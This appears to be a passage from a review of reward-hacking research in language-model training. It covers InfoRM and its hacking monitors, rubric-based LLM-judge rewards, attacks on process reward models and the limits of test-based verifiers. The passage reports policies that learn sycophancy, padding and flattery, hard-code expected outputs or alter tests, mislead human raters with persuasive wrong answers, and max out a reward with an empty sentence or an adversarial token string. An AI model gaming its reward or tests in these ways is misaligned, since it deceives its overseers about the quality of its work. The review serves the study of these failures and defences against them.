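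The same calculation would apply if the second feature were whether a summary gives the cost of the wall, which readers may want to know. The objective contains only people's choices, so it can't distinguish a bias from a minor but legitimate preference. It removes features that predict choices poorly for the amount of information they take up. A flaw that strongly sways raters, such as a convincing false argument, would not be removed.

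### From an answer to a score

Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly for text, so InfoRM maximises a lower bound on the objective instead. During training, it turns each answer into a score in three steps:

1. A language model reads the prompt and the answer. An added layer then outputs a mean m and a spread v for each number in the latent code.
2. The program draws random noise ε from a standard normal distribution and computes each number as s = m + v · ε.
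3. A small network g converts the whole code into a reward, g(s).

For a preferred answer x⁺ and a rejected answer x⁻, training maximises

log σ( g(s⁺) − g(s⁻) ) − β [ KL( p(s|x⁺) ‖ N(0, I) ) + KL( p(s|x⁻) ‖ N(0, I) ) ]

The first part is the usual Bradley-Terry term, where σ is again the logistic function. The second part compares each answer's distribution of codes with N(0, I), a standard normal distribution that is the same for every answer.

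For one number in the code, this KL divergence is ½(m² + v² − 1 − log v²). It is zero when m is 0 and v is 1, because the number is then pure noise and carries no information about the answer. To record something clearly, the model has to move m away from zero or reduce v. With m at 2 and v at 0.5, the divergence is 2.3, which adds a penalty of 0.23 to the loss when β is 0.1. Recording a feature therefore lowers the total loss only if it reduces the error in predicting preferences by more than the penalty it adds.

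This version also penalizes the useful information in the code, since it bounds I(X;S) instead of I(X;S|Y). The difference is small. Because I(X;S) equals I(X;S|Y) + I(S;Y), setting β to 0.1 here is equivalent to setting it to about 0.11 in the original objective. In Miao and colleagues' chatbot experiments, a code of 128 numbers and a β of 0.1 worked best.

The InfoRM paper also cites a theorem that limits how much worse a reward model does on new data than on its training data, and the limit tightens as I(X;S) shrinks. But the theorem applies only when the new data comes from the same distribution as the training data, and reinforcement learning moves the policy towards different answers. The case for InfoRM as a defence against hacking therefore rests on experiments.

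### A simulation with flipped labels

Miao and colleagues began with the gold-model design, in which a large reward model replaces human raters. Their policy had 1.4 billion parameters, the gold model 7 billion, and the proxy reward models between 70 million and 1.4 billion. The starting policy wrote pairs of answers to 20,000 instructions, and the gold model chose the better answer in each pair. In a second version of the data, the researchers flipped 25% of these labels to imitate disagreement among raters. They then trained the policy with PPO on another 20,000 instructions.

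With a standard proxy of 1.4 billion parameters, the gold score eventually fell while the proxy score kept rising. Flipped labels also made training much less stable. With InfoRM, both scores kept rising whether or not the labels contained errors. Switching to InfoRM raised the final gold score more than enlarging a standard reward model did, though InfoRM also improved with size. When the researchers trained the policy on instructions from a different collection, the standard model's results got significantly worse, while InfoRM's stayed relatively stable.

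They also tried adding a KL penalty to the standard model with the flipped labels. Raising its weight to 0.001 helped, but higher weights reduced the final gold score. InfoRM did better than every setting they tried.

Randomly flipping labels tests resistance to noise more than resistance to misgeneralisation. The flips don't depend on the answers, so no feature of the text can predict them. A reward model can fit the flipped labels only by memorising individual pairs, and a narrow code makes that harder. But real raters make systematic errors, so a more realistic test would flip labels in favour of a chosen feature, such as length, and check how strong that bias must be before InfoRM starts to reward that feature.

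### Results with 7-billion-parameter chatbots

The next experiments used human preferences. Miao and colleagues started from Vicuna, an open chatbot with 7 billion parameters, and trained reward models of the same size on conversations that the AI company Anthropic had collected. For a separate summarisation task, they used posts from Reddit. GPT-4 compared each pair of answers from the resulting policies twice, once in each order, to offset any preference for the first or second position.

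The table gives the percentage of comparisons that InfoRM won and lost, and the rest were ties. Miao and colleagues used the best settings they found for each method compared with InfoRM. The ensemble combines the scores of several reward models, and WARM averages the weights of several models into one.

| Rival | Anthropic-Helpful | Anthropic-Harmless | AlpacaFarm | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
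| Standard reward model | 54.5–12.0 | 54.2–13.3 | 45.1–23.5 | 70.4–11.6 |
| Standard with KL penalty | 49.0–19.5 | 44.3–11.4 | 38.5–26.3 | 68.6–9.8 |
| Ensemble | 43.1–23.8 | 49.3–15.9 | 37.3–24.9 | 61.4–10.5 |
| WARM | 41.1–25.5 | 49.3–12.2 | 30.3–29.2 | 63.1–18.3 |

On Anthropic-Helpful, which contains ordinary requests for help, InfoRM tied with the standard model in 33.5% of comparisons and with the KL penalty in 31.5%. InfoRM's lead was generally smallest on AlpacaFarm, where it was almost level with WARM. AlpacaFarm is the only one of these test sets that differs from the training data, so it is the most relevant test of a method designed to improve generalisation.

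Any preference GPT-4 has for long answers probably doesn't explain the wins, because policies trained with InfoRM wrote much shorter answers than those trained with the standard model. But GPT-4 may share other biases with the reward models, and Miao and colleagues acknowledge that its win rates depend on how the prompt is written.

The standard reward model and InfoRM were almost equally accurate on held-out Anthropic-Helpful preferences, at 73.6% and 73.7%. The policies trained with them still performed very differently, which is further evidence that a reward model's accuracy on data like its training data predicts little about how well the resulting policy will perform. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions and is unlike the training data, InfoRM was more accurate, at 46.9% compared with 40.6% for the standard model.

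The largest models in these experiments had 7 billion parameters, and Miao and colleagues leave much larger ones to future work. Their results don't show whether a bottleneck would help a larger reward model as much, given that larger reward models are already harder to overoptimise, or whether a more capable policy would find exploits that the bottleneck doesn't filter out.

### The Cluster Separation Index

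InfoRM's designers also used its latent code to look for hacking during training. They asked GPT-4 to label an answer as hacked if it was repetitive, overcautious or far from what the user had asked. When they plotted the latent codes, most of the hacked answers lay far from the starting model's answers. The Cluster Separation Index (CSI) measures this separation.

Suppose the latent code has only two numbers, and the starting model's answers have the codes (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The trained policy has written ten answers.

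1. A clustering algorithm groups the policy's codes, and CSI uses the centre of each group. Here, eight answers form a group centred at (0, 0.5), and two form another centred at (4, 4).
2. The program measures the distance from each centre to the nearest code from the starting model. These distances are 0.5 and 5.
3. It multiplies each distance by the number of answers in the group and adds the results: 8 × 0.5 + 2 × 5 = 14.

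If all ten answers had belonged to the first group, the index would have been 5. Two unusual answers have nearly tripled it.

On Anthropic-Helpful, the index for the policy trained with a standard reward model jumped between steps 600 and 700 and stayed high, while the index for the policy trained with InfoRM remained much lower. Miao and colleagues found that jumps in the index coincided with the appearance of outliers on each of 16 datasets. They also propose stopping training when the latest change in the index is more than ten times the average of the earlier changes.

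The agreement between jumps and outliers largely follows from the definition of CSI, which measures distance from the starting model's answers. A policy that learned a useful new style might also move away from those answers. The index is a possible sign of hacking because it matches GPT-4's labels, but these cover only faults visible in the text. Wen and colleagues' persuasive wrong answers would not meet any of the three criteria.

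Another weakness is that the calculation can miss isolated answers. It uses the DBSCAN algorithm, which in its usual implementation gives all isolated points the same label, and the published pseudocode treats each label as a group with a single centre. Two isolated answers at (10, 0) and (−10, 0) would therefore have their centre at (0, 0) and add nothing to the index, although both are far from every starting answer.

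CSI also depends on the bottleneck. In a standard reward model's internal space, outliers were not reliably hacked answers. Developers who use another reward model can still monitor their policy with CSI, but they must also train an InfoRM and run it on a set of test answers throughout training. Miao and colleagues note that this delays detection somewhat.

### A different distance and a new penalty

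In October 2025, the group published an extension that replaced CSI. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, used the Mahalanobis distance, which takes into account how much the starting model's codes vary in each direction:

D(s) = √( (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ) )

Here μ is the average of the starting model's codes, and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how the numbers vary separately and together. Suppose the codes have a standard deviation of 5 in one direction and 0.5 in another, and the two vary independently. An answer 4 units from the average in the first direction has a distance of 0.8, which is ordinary, while an answer 2 units away in the second has a distance of 4, which is very unusual. Euclidean distance, which CSI uses, would rank the first answer as further away.

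In a test on one model and dataset, Mahalanobis distance clearly separated hacked answers from normal ones, while the two groups' Euclidean distances overlapped heavily. This casts some doubt on CSI, which uses Euclidean distance, although CSI measures from the centres of groups instead of from individual answers.

The extension uses the new distance in two ways. The first is to measure the share of a policy's answers that are outliers, called the Mahalanobis Outlier Probability. An answer is an outlier if fewer than 1% of the starting model's answers would have a larger distance, assuming that model's codes follow a normal distribution. In standard training runs, the share of outliers stayed low at first and then rose sharply. Stopping a run at that point gave better results than training with a KL penalty. The second use, called IBL, penalizes unusual latent codes during reinforcement learning.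 The policy receives r(x, y) − γ D(s), where γ sets the penalty's strength.

The new experiments also tested the original InfoRM on more models, and the results were less favourable than in 2024. The table shows InfoRM's wins and losses against a standard reward model with a KL penalty, again judged by GPT-4.

| Policy | InfoRM, Anthropic-Helpful | InfoRM, Anthropic-Harmless | InfoRM with IBL, Anthropic-Harmless |
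|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 64.4–9.9 | 34.9–28.4 | 42.8–16.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 70.5–9.1 | 37.6–32.9 | 45.2–20.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 62.1–14.7 | 29.7–37.8 | 33.9–27.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 63.1–12.1 | 25.1–27.3 | 42.1–18.8 |

InfoRM alone lost on Anthropic-Harmless, a set of safety-related requests, with two of the four models, though the Llama 3 result was close. In the 2024 paper, it had won on this set by 44.3% to 11.4%. The mix of training prompts may explain the change. The extension's main runs used equal numbers of prompts from the two Anthropic sets, and Miao and colleagues found that safety-related prompts were more prone to hacking. The extension reprints the 2024 figures almost unchanged as results from a setting that used twice as many helpful prompts and that it describes as having a lower risk of hacking. The 2024 paper's main results therefore seem to come from this lower-risk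 setting.

A fairer test of IBL compares it with a KL penalty when both policies use InfoRM. On Anthropic-Helpful, IBL won 51% to 62% of comparisons and lost 13% to 17%. On Anthropic-Harmless, its lead was only about four to six points. Miao and colleagues think IBL helps because it leaves the policy free to change its wording as long as the latent code stays ordinary, whereas a KL penalty applies to the probability of every token.

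They also give a theoretical argument that makes the penalty plausible but doesn't prove that it works for the system they tested. If the reward is a weighted sum of the numbers in the latent code, and the preference data leaves some uncertainty about the weights, the lowest plausible reward is the estimated reward minus a multiple of a distance like D(s). IBL then amounts to trusting the reward model less where it has little data. But InfoRM computes the reward from the code with a small neural network, not a weighted sum. The argument also assumes that the answers in the preference data come from the same distribution as the starting model's answers, whereas these experiments used Anthropic's existing preference data and policies that had first been trained on other conversations.

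### Energy loss inside the policy

In *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, the same group (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also looked for signs of hacking in the policy itself. A language model passes text through layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The group defines a list's energy as the sum of its absolute values, and a layer's energy loss as its input energy minus its output energy. If (3, −2, 1) enters a layer and (1, −1, 0.5) comes out, the energy falls from 6 to 2.5, a loss of 3.5. For a whole answer, the group averages this loss over the tokens.

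In four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, energy loss in the final layer rose gradually during reinforcement learning. Answers that GPT-4 labelled as hacked had especially high values. Earlier layers showed less consistent patterns. The researchers then added a penalty to PPO:

r(x, y) − η | ΔE₀(x) − ΔE(x) |

ΔE₀ is the final-layer energy loss of the starting model for the same prompt, ΔE is that of the policy being trained, and η is the strength of the penalty. The method, called EPPO, doesn't need a special reward model, unlike IBL.

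With Llama 3 8B, EPPO won 40% of comparisons with InfoRM on Anthropic-Helpful and lost 21%. On Anthropic-Harmless, it won 48% and lost 20%. The two methods combined beat InfoRM alone by 46% to 17% on Anthropic-Helpful and by 60% to 15% on Anthropic-Harmless. InfoRM's bottleneck therefore left some problems that a penalty on the policy could reduce. GPT-4 also judged these comparisons. Miao and colleagues report that people agreed with more than 95% of GPT-4's hacking labels, which supports using it to spot repetition, excessive caution and irrelevance, but not factual errors.

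Their explanation is that high energy loss makes answers less relevant to the prompt. They prove an upper limit on the mutual information between prompt and answer:

I(X;Y) ≤ E[ (ΔE + α)² ] / (2s²) + log √(2πs²)

In this formula, X is the prompt, Y is the answer, s is a positive constant, and α is the average output energy minus the average input energy. Since α is the negative of the average energy loss, the expectation is the variance of the energy loss. Raising the loss by the same amount for every prompt would not change the limit.

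For an individual prompt, a higher energy loss lowers the upper limit on relevance only while the loss is below average. Above that point, it raises the limit. Hacked answers have unusually high energy loss, so they fall in this upper range, where Miao and colleagues acknowledge that the effect is an open question. Their second theorem limits relevance by the final layer's output energy, which they observed falling during training. But a lower limit doesn't mean that relevance has fallen, since it may already have been well below the limit.

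Their direct measurements are more convincing. They compared how predictable an answer was with and without the preceding conversation, since a relevant answer should be much easier to predict with it. In three models, answers with excessive energy loss depended less on the conversation. This is a correlation, and it best supports claims about answers that drift off the subject. A policy could also hack a reward with a false answer that addresses the question exactly.

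### InfoRM in another group's experiments

The results above all come from InfoRM's own designers. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared InfoRM and other methods with their own, using three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and measuring particular kinds of hacking. Their test is independent, but it does not replicate the original runs, and researchers may tune a rival method less carefully than their own.

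The sycophancy rate below comes from a test of whether a model keeps to a correct answer when the user disagrees. In the programming task, a model could game the reward by writing the expected outputs directly into its code or altering the tests, and the researchers measured real success with separate, hidden tests. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Measure | Before reinforcement learning | PPO, standard reward model | PPO, InfoRM |
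|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy rate | 34.1% | 67.6% | 43.7% |
| Helpfulness score | 44.8 | 79.2 | 65.2 |
| Answer length in tokens | 142 | 341 | 206 |
| Programs that game the tests | 3.8% | 56.9% | 36.1% |
| Programs that pass hidden tests | 31.6% | 37.1% | 36.0% |

InfoRM reduced every kind of hacking compared with the standard reward model, and the other two models showed the same pattern. But InfoRM did not eliminate hacking, since sycophancy was still higher than before reinforcement learning and more than a third of the programs gamed their tests.

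InfoRM also reduced the benefits of training. With it, Llama 3.1 8B made about 59% of the helpfulness gain it made with the standard reward model, and its sycophancy increased about 29% as much. In programming, it made 80% of the gain on hidden tests, with 61% of the increase in gaming. The bottleneck therefore suppresses both wanted and unwanted features, though it seems to suppress the unwanted ones more.

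Part of this pattern could arise because the policy changed less. An ordinary PPO run stopped early might also gain much of the helpfulness before most of the sycophancy appeared. Comparing policies trained with the two reward models at the same KL divergence from the starting model, or at the same helpfulness score, would show how much of the improvement comes from the bottleneck.

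## What happens when the reward comes from a language-model judge or a rubric?

In InfoRM, a reward model learns during training which features of an answer to keep. With a rubric, someone lists the desired features in advance, and an LLM judge checks an answer for each one. Developers use rubrics for tasks where no program can tell a good answer from a bad one, such as giving medical advice or explaining research.

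A judge can also give the whole answer a single mark. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which one model repeatedly revised its text in response to another model's marks. The marks kept rising while the true quality fell, even though neither model's weights changed. With a rubric, the judge answers narrower questions, but a policy can still score well by producing text that appeals to the judge rather than serves the reader. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists flattery, self-praise and padding as typical exploits. It introduces CHERRL, a testbed that plants known biases in a judge so that researchers can study how those biases lead to hacking.

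### From criteria to a number

A rubric can also give negative weights to features that an answer should avoid. A common formula is

R = (weights of wanted features present + sizes of the weights of unwanted features absent) / (sizes of all weights)

Suppose a rubric for the flood-wall article has four criteria, with the weights shown in brackets:

| Answer | Says the council approved the wall (5) | Gives the day (2) | Names the flood wall (1) | Makes an unsupported claim (−2) | Reward |
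|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The council voted on Tuesday to build a flood wall. | yes | yes | yes | no | 10/10 = 1.0 |
| The council discussed a flood wall on Tuesday. | no | yes | yes | no | 5/10 = 0.5 |
| The council voted on Tuesday to reject a flood wall. | no | yes | yes | yes | 3/10 = 0.3 |
| (blank) | no | no | no | no | 2/10 = 0.2 |

The blank answer earns 0.2 for avoiding unsupported claims. The medical benchmark HealthBench instead subtracts penalties and divides by the positive weights alone, which would give the blank answer 0 and the false one 0.125. Both formulas give the same GRPO update when GRPO rescales each reward by the average and spread of its group.

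This reward can go wrong in two ways. The judge might wrongly infer approval from "discussed" and give the second answer full marks. Or it might apply the rubric correctly and still give 1.0 to a 300-word answer that contains all three facts and a lot of padding, because no criterion covers length.

### Judges that give too much credit

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues measured these two failures separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (ICML 2026). They used GRPO to train an open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science prompts, each with its own rubric. One judge supplied the reward. At intervals, a panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the policy's answers against the same rubrics, but they did not use the panel's grades in training. For each subject, they ran the experiment once with a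 weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B.

The paper calls the training judge a verifier, though it is a language model and not a checking program. A verifier failure occurs when the judge credits a criterion that the panel rejects. The paper tracks these failures with an exploitation rate, computed every 25 training steps. The rate covers the criteria that the judge credits now but did not credit at the previous check, and it is the share of them, by weight, that all three panel members reject. If the newly credited criteria are worth ten points and the whole panel rejects criteria worth four of those points, the rate is 40%.

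| | Medicine, weak judge | Medicine, strong judge | Science, weak judge | Science, strong judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training | 82.9% | 92.1% | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| Exploitation rate during training | 39% → 65% | 15–21%, no rise | 63% → 75% | 19–28%, no rise |

With the weak judge, the training reward kept rising after the panel's score had levelled off. In medicine, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to about 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450. Training with the weak judge therefore improved the policy before most of the additional credit the judge gave became false. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters reached higher panel scores, but their exploitation rates also rose by about 25 percentage points.

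A high exploitation rate doesn't by itself show that the policy learned to exploit the judge. A judge that errs at random also gives some new false credit at every check, and false credit makes up a growing share of new credit as real improvements become rarer. But random errors disappear about as often as they appear, so they would not keep raising the training reward. A rising reward with a flat panel score is therefore better evidence of hacking than the exploitation rate alone.

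The panel also makes mistakes, and one of its members comes from OpenAI, which made both training judges. Mahmoud and colleagues checked all the models against experts' pass-or-fail marks, using a score out of 100 that weights passes and fails equally. Panel members scored between 79 and 81, the strong judge 80, and the weak judge 76 in medicine and 75 in science. The two training judges were therefore only four or five points apart on ordinary answers, but the results of training with them differed greatly. Because the strong judge agreed with the experts about as well as the panel members, some of the credit that the panel refused may have been deserved.

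HealthBench tested the policies with different rubrics and a different grader. The score of the policy trained with the weak judge rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 and stayed close to that score.

Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 explain 53,447 cases of false credit and sorted the explanations into three groups. In 36% of cases, the criterion required several things and the answer included only some of them. In 35%, the judge credited something the answer didn't say. In 29%, the judge accepted a related idea, or just the right topic, in place of the exact claim. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions were nearly the same for both and barely changed during training.

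Three frontier judges are expensive to run at every check, so the paper also proposes a measure that needs no judge, the self-internalization gap. The researchers show the policy the rubric, have it write answers, and calculate how much less probable those answers would be if the policy had not seen the rubric. The gap shrinks as the policy learns to meet the rubric's criteria without being shown them. Within each run, the gap's correlation with the panel's score was 0.91 to 0.97 in magnitude, and the gap was smallest within 100 steps of that score's peak. A developer could therefore use it to decide when to stop training, though it can't reveal a fault in the rubric.

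This check also showed how much the score depends on seeing the rubric. When the untrained model could see the medical rubrics, the panel gave it 0.75, about twice the highest score the weak-judge run reached without them. The model could already make most of the points the rubrics rewarded, but needed the rubrics to select them.

### Answers that meet the rubric and get worse

To look for faults in the rubrics, Mahmoud and colleagues took 500 medical prompts and compared the original model's answers with those of the policy trained with the strong judge. When the panel used the rubrics, it preferred the trained policy on about 86% of prompts. Without the rubrics, the same three models preferred the original model on about 78%. They also rated both sets of answers from 1 to 7:

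| | Original model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall quality | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was on criteria for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and less than 9% was on criteria for avoiding errors or other faults. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that answers met rose from 28% to 43%, while the share of avoidance criteria they met fell from 52% to 50%. The largest gain was on criteria for advice such as "see a doctor", from 26% to 60%.

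Some rubrics explicitly require padding. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reproduces one from the same collection, RubricHub, for a probability question about a die roll whose answer is one half. The rubric requires at least four numbered sections with descriptive headings, as well as a concise explanation. A medical rubric in the collection requires two synonyms for a child's elbow injury to appear at least twice each.

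Longer answers also contained more false claims. Mahmoud and colleagues followed the same prompts through training and found that meeting more inclusion criteria correlated with the number of false claims (0.20), but hardly at all with the proportion of claims that were false. This suggests that the policy made more errors mainly because it made more claims. These are correlations, and the researchers did not retrain with rebalanced rubrics to see whether the problem went away.

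In the comparison without rubrics, the judges had instructions to pay special attention to factual correctness and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. Those instructions are sensible for medical advice, but they penalise the pattern that training had produced, so neutral instructions might have given a smaller gap. No doctors or patients compared the two sets of answers.

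Training with a stronger judge reduced the loss of quality. In medicine, overall quality fell by 2.3 points with the weak judge and about 1 point with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.7 points with the weak judge and 0.3 with the strong one. Even in the best case, science with the strong judge, the trained policy won only 37.6% of comparisons with the original model when the judges had no rubric.

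On HealthBench's prompts, the overall rating fell by only 0.24. Mahmoud and colleagues say the smaller effects there are consistent with HealthBench's better-balanced rubrics, which give 22.5% of their weight to avoiding faults. But those rubrics can't explain the smaller fall in the overall rating, because the policy wasn't trained with them and the rating was made without a rubric.

### Rubrics that reward unsupported claims

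Language models now write many of the rubrics used in training, and these rubrics can contain factual mistakes. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models to write rubrics for 150 questions that demand a conclusion the supplied evidence can't support. One question asks for the exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, but the evidence includes no prevention trials. One generated rubric gave full credit on a criterion for answering "0.0%", as if the lack of trials showed that the drug had no effect. An answer that asserted this figure scored 100, while an honest answer scored 36.

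To find such failures, Qin and colleagues had a model read each rubric and write an answer to maximise the score. They counted a rubric as exploited if that answer scored at least as high as an honest one while making claims that went beyond what the evidence supported. The rate ranged from 8% for rubrics written by Claude Opus 5 to 26% for those written by GPT-5.4-mini. But Opus 5 also wrote the attacking answers and checked their claims. On 45 harder questions, changing only the checker's configuration moved one model's rate from 33% to 76%.

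In training, the policy normally can't read the rubric and would have to find such answers by trial and error. These rates therefore measure how many rubrics contain an exploitable mistake, not how often a policy would exploit one. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes fixing defects in rubrics before training.

### Dropping criteria at random

Yang and colleagues change how training uses a rubric without changing its text. They reason that a fixed rubric gives the policy a fixed target. If a bulleted summary satisfies "well organised" on one prompt, it does so on thousands, and every update reinforces the habit of writing one.

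They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded answers to prompts from other collections. Its grades were the gold score, and the training judge's grades on the same answers were the proxy score. In ordinary medical training of the 8-billion-parameter model, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score rose to 72%. The gap widened from 29 to as much as 44 points. In science training, the gold score fell about 22 points from its peak.

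The overclaim fraction is the share of criteria that the training judge marks as met and the gold judge rejects. If criteria count equally, the proxy–gold gap equals the overclaim fraction minus the share of criteria that only the gold judge marks as met. At step 600 in medicine, the gap was 41.5% minus 2.5%, or 39 percentage points. Because the second kind of disagreement is rare, the gap and the overclaim fraction are nearly the same measurement, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation of hacking.

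The method, Rubric Dropout, removes a random part of each rubric at every training step, always leaving at least three criteria, and computes the reward from those that remain. All answers to the same prompt are scored with the same reduced rubric, because otherwise the training algorithm would compare scores based on different criteria. Evaluation uses the full rubric. The table gives results for the 8-billion-parameter model. All rows except the peak are averages over steps 400 to 600.

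| | Medicine, no dropout | Medicine, 30% | Medicine, 50% | Science, no dropout | Science, 30% | Science, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak gold score | 31.2 | 30.9 | 31.5 | 67.5 | 69.4 | 69.8 |
| Late gold score | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| Overclaim fraction | 40.4 | 38.9 | 37.2 | 37.3 | 29.8 | 29.5 |
| Proxy–gold gap | 40.3 | 38.7 | 38.4 | 37.2 | 29.9 | 29.5 |

Dropout made little difference to the peak scores but slowed the decline that followed. In science, the gold score fell 21.5 points from its peak by step 600 without dropout, and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. Stopping science training without dropout at its peak would have given a gold score of 67.5, about ten points higher than continuing with dropout. Finding the peak requires a gold judge, which in this case cost at least 20 times as much per token as the training judge, but a developer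 needs it only for occasional checks.

The medical gains are also within the variation between runs. Yang and colleagues ran most settings once, but ran 50% dropout twice for the 4-billion-parameter medical model. The two runs had late gold scores of 26.2 and 23.1, compared with 23.2 for ordinary training without dropout. The higher score produced the paper's largest medical gain, 3 points. The science gains of 6 to 7 points for the 8-billion-parameter model are harder to attribute to chance, though they also come from single runs.

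Yang and colleagues suggest that dropout works by adding noise to narrow advantages. Suppose two answers each beat their group's average by one point. One gets the whole point from a single criterion, and the other gets a tenth of a point from each of ten criteria. With half the criteria dropped, both still lead by 0.5 on average, but the standard deviation of the lead is 0.5 for the narrow answer and only 0.16 for the broadly better one. Training should therefore progress more slowly towards narrow exploits.

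Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not an established mechanism. The intuition is weakest for shortcuts that work on every prompt, such as a template. Different criteria are dropped for each prompt, so the noise should largely average out over a batch, while the template's average lead remains.

Many rubrics state the same requirement more than once, so dropping one copy leaves the other in place. A variant called Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops each group together. At a rate of 50%, independent dropout removes both copies of a requirement about a quarter of the time, whereas Block Dropout removes them about half the time. In six comparisons, Block Dropout's late gold scores were 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than independent dropout's. The 2.8-point difference comes from the 4-billion-parameter medical model and uses the weaker of the two independent-dropout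 runs. When the earlier run of each method is compared instead, Block Dropout scores 1.1 points lower.

### Scoring each step of the reasoning

For mathematics, developers can have a judge assess the working as well as the answer. A process reward model is trained to score each step of a solution. In principle, it can show where the reasoning went wrong, which a check of the final answer can't.

Process reward models are good at choosing between finished solutions. Liu and colleagues cite a comparison on competition mathematics in which selecting from 1,860 attempts with a process reward model gave the correct answer 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for a model that scored whole solutions. The advantage of process reward models is less clear in reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues report that outcome rewards can work better there, and that policies have learned to add correct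 but irrelevant steps.

*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) tested two families of open process reward models. At each step, Skywork's models estimate the chance that the solution will succeed, so the reward is the last step's score. Qwen's model looks for the first mistake, so the reward is the lowest step score. If three steps score 0.9, 0.4 and 0.8, the reward is 0.8 under Skywork's rule and 0.4 under Qwen's.

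Rewording a solution without changing its mathematics barely affected the reward from either Qwen's model or Skywork's 7-billion-parameter model. Inserting a false assumption lowered Qwen's reward by 0.78 on average, but Skywork's by only 0.15. The researchers then searched for token strings that raise the reward of flawed solutions. One 100-token string raised the average reward that Skywork's 1.5-billion-parameter model gave eight such solutions from 0.24 to 0.95, and it worked almost as well on eight new ones. The same search failed against Qwen's model.

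Finally, they used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on problems from the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition. The process reward was the only training signal, and they tracked true accuracy separately.

With Skywork's 1.5-billion-parameter model, the reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%, or about one problem in 30. To see what the policy had learned, Tiwari and colleagues had its solutions to the 2025 problems reworded. The average reward was 0.246 for the original policy, 0.641 for the trained policy, and 0.472 for the trained policy after rewording. Rewording removed 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%, which they attribute to style. The 57% that survived rewording does not necessarily reflect better reasoning, since nearly all the answers were still wrong.

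When Qwen's model supplied the reward, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to write only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." A solution with no mathematical claims contains no mistakes, so even its lowest step score is perfect. Qwen's model had resisted the token search but still failed completely in training, which suggests that attacking fixed solutions is a poor way to test how a reward model will hold up in training.

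The problems were so hard that this policy rarely produced a correct solution for training to reinforce. Rewarding correct answers might also have left accuracy near zero, but Tiwari and colleagues report no such run for comparison. The experiment shows that these scores can rise to their maximum without any progress, but it doesn't show that they would mislead a policy that could already solve some of the problems. Liu and colleagues describe several methods that combine the two kinds of reward. One, for writing code, counts the process reward only if the final program is correct, so an empty opening sentence would earn nothing on its own.

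### The case for rubrics

No such check exists for a medical conversation. Without rubrics, developers would mostly have to rely on a judge's single overall score or a reward model, and policies can game both. Qin and colleagues cite *Rubrics as Rewards*, which reports relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond compared with training on a judge's overall scores. HealthBench itself uses rubrics, so part of the larger gain may reflect a better fit to that style of grading. The smaller gain is more convincing because GPQA-Diamond is a multiple-choice science test, where padding an answer doesn't raise the score.

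Rubrics also make hacking easier to study. Mahmoud and colleagues could trace false credit to particular criteria because the rubric scored each one separately, which a single overall score would not allow. Their results support using rubrics with a strong judge, giving more weight to avoiding errors, and regularly having graders compare the trained model with the original without seeing the rubric. These comparisons matter most, because the medical policy trained with the strong judge kept its gains on HealthBench while the panel, judging without a rubric, rated its answers a full point lower than the original model's.

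## Can tests and answer checkers be gamed too?

Verifiers avoid the weaknesses that come from imitating human taste. A program that compares a solution's final answer with the known result gives no extra reward for length or flattery. It also takes little compute and returns the same result every time. According to *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) has improved reasoning in mathematics and coding, but these gains depend on how reliably the verifier judges correctness.

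That condition is hard to meet. Wen and colleagues used a verifier to train the programming model that misled its raters, but the verifier ran only the two easiest tests for each problem.

### What a verifier leaves unchecked

A test suite checks only the inputs it contains. Suppose a function should return the largest number in a list, and every list in the tests is in ascending order. A function that returns the last number passes every test.

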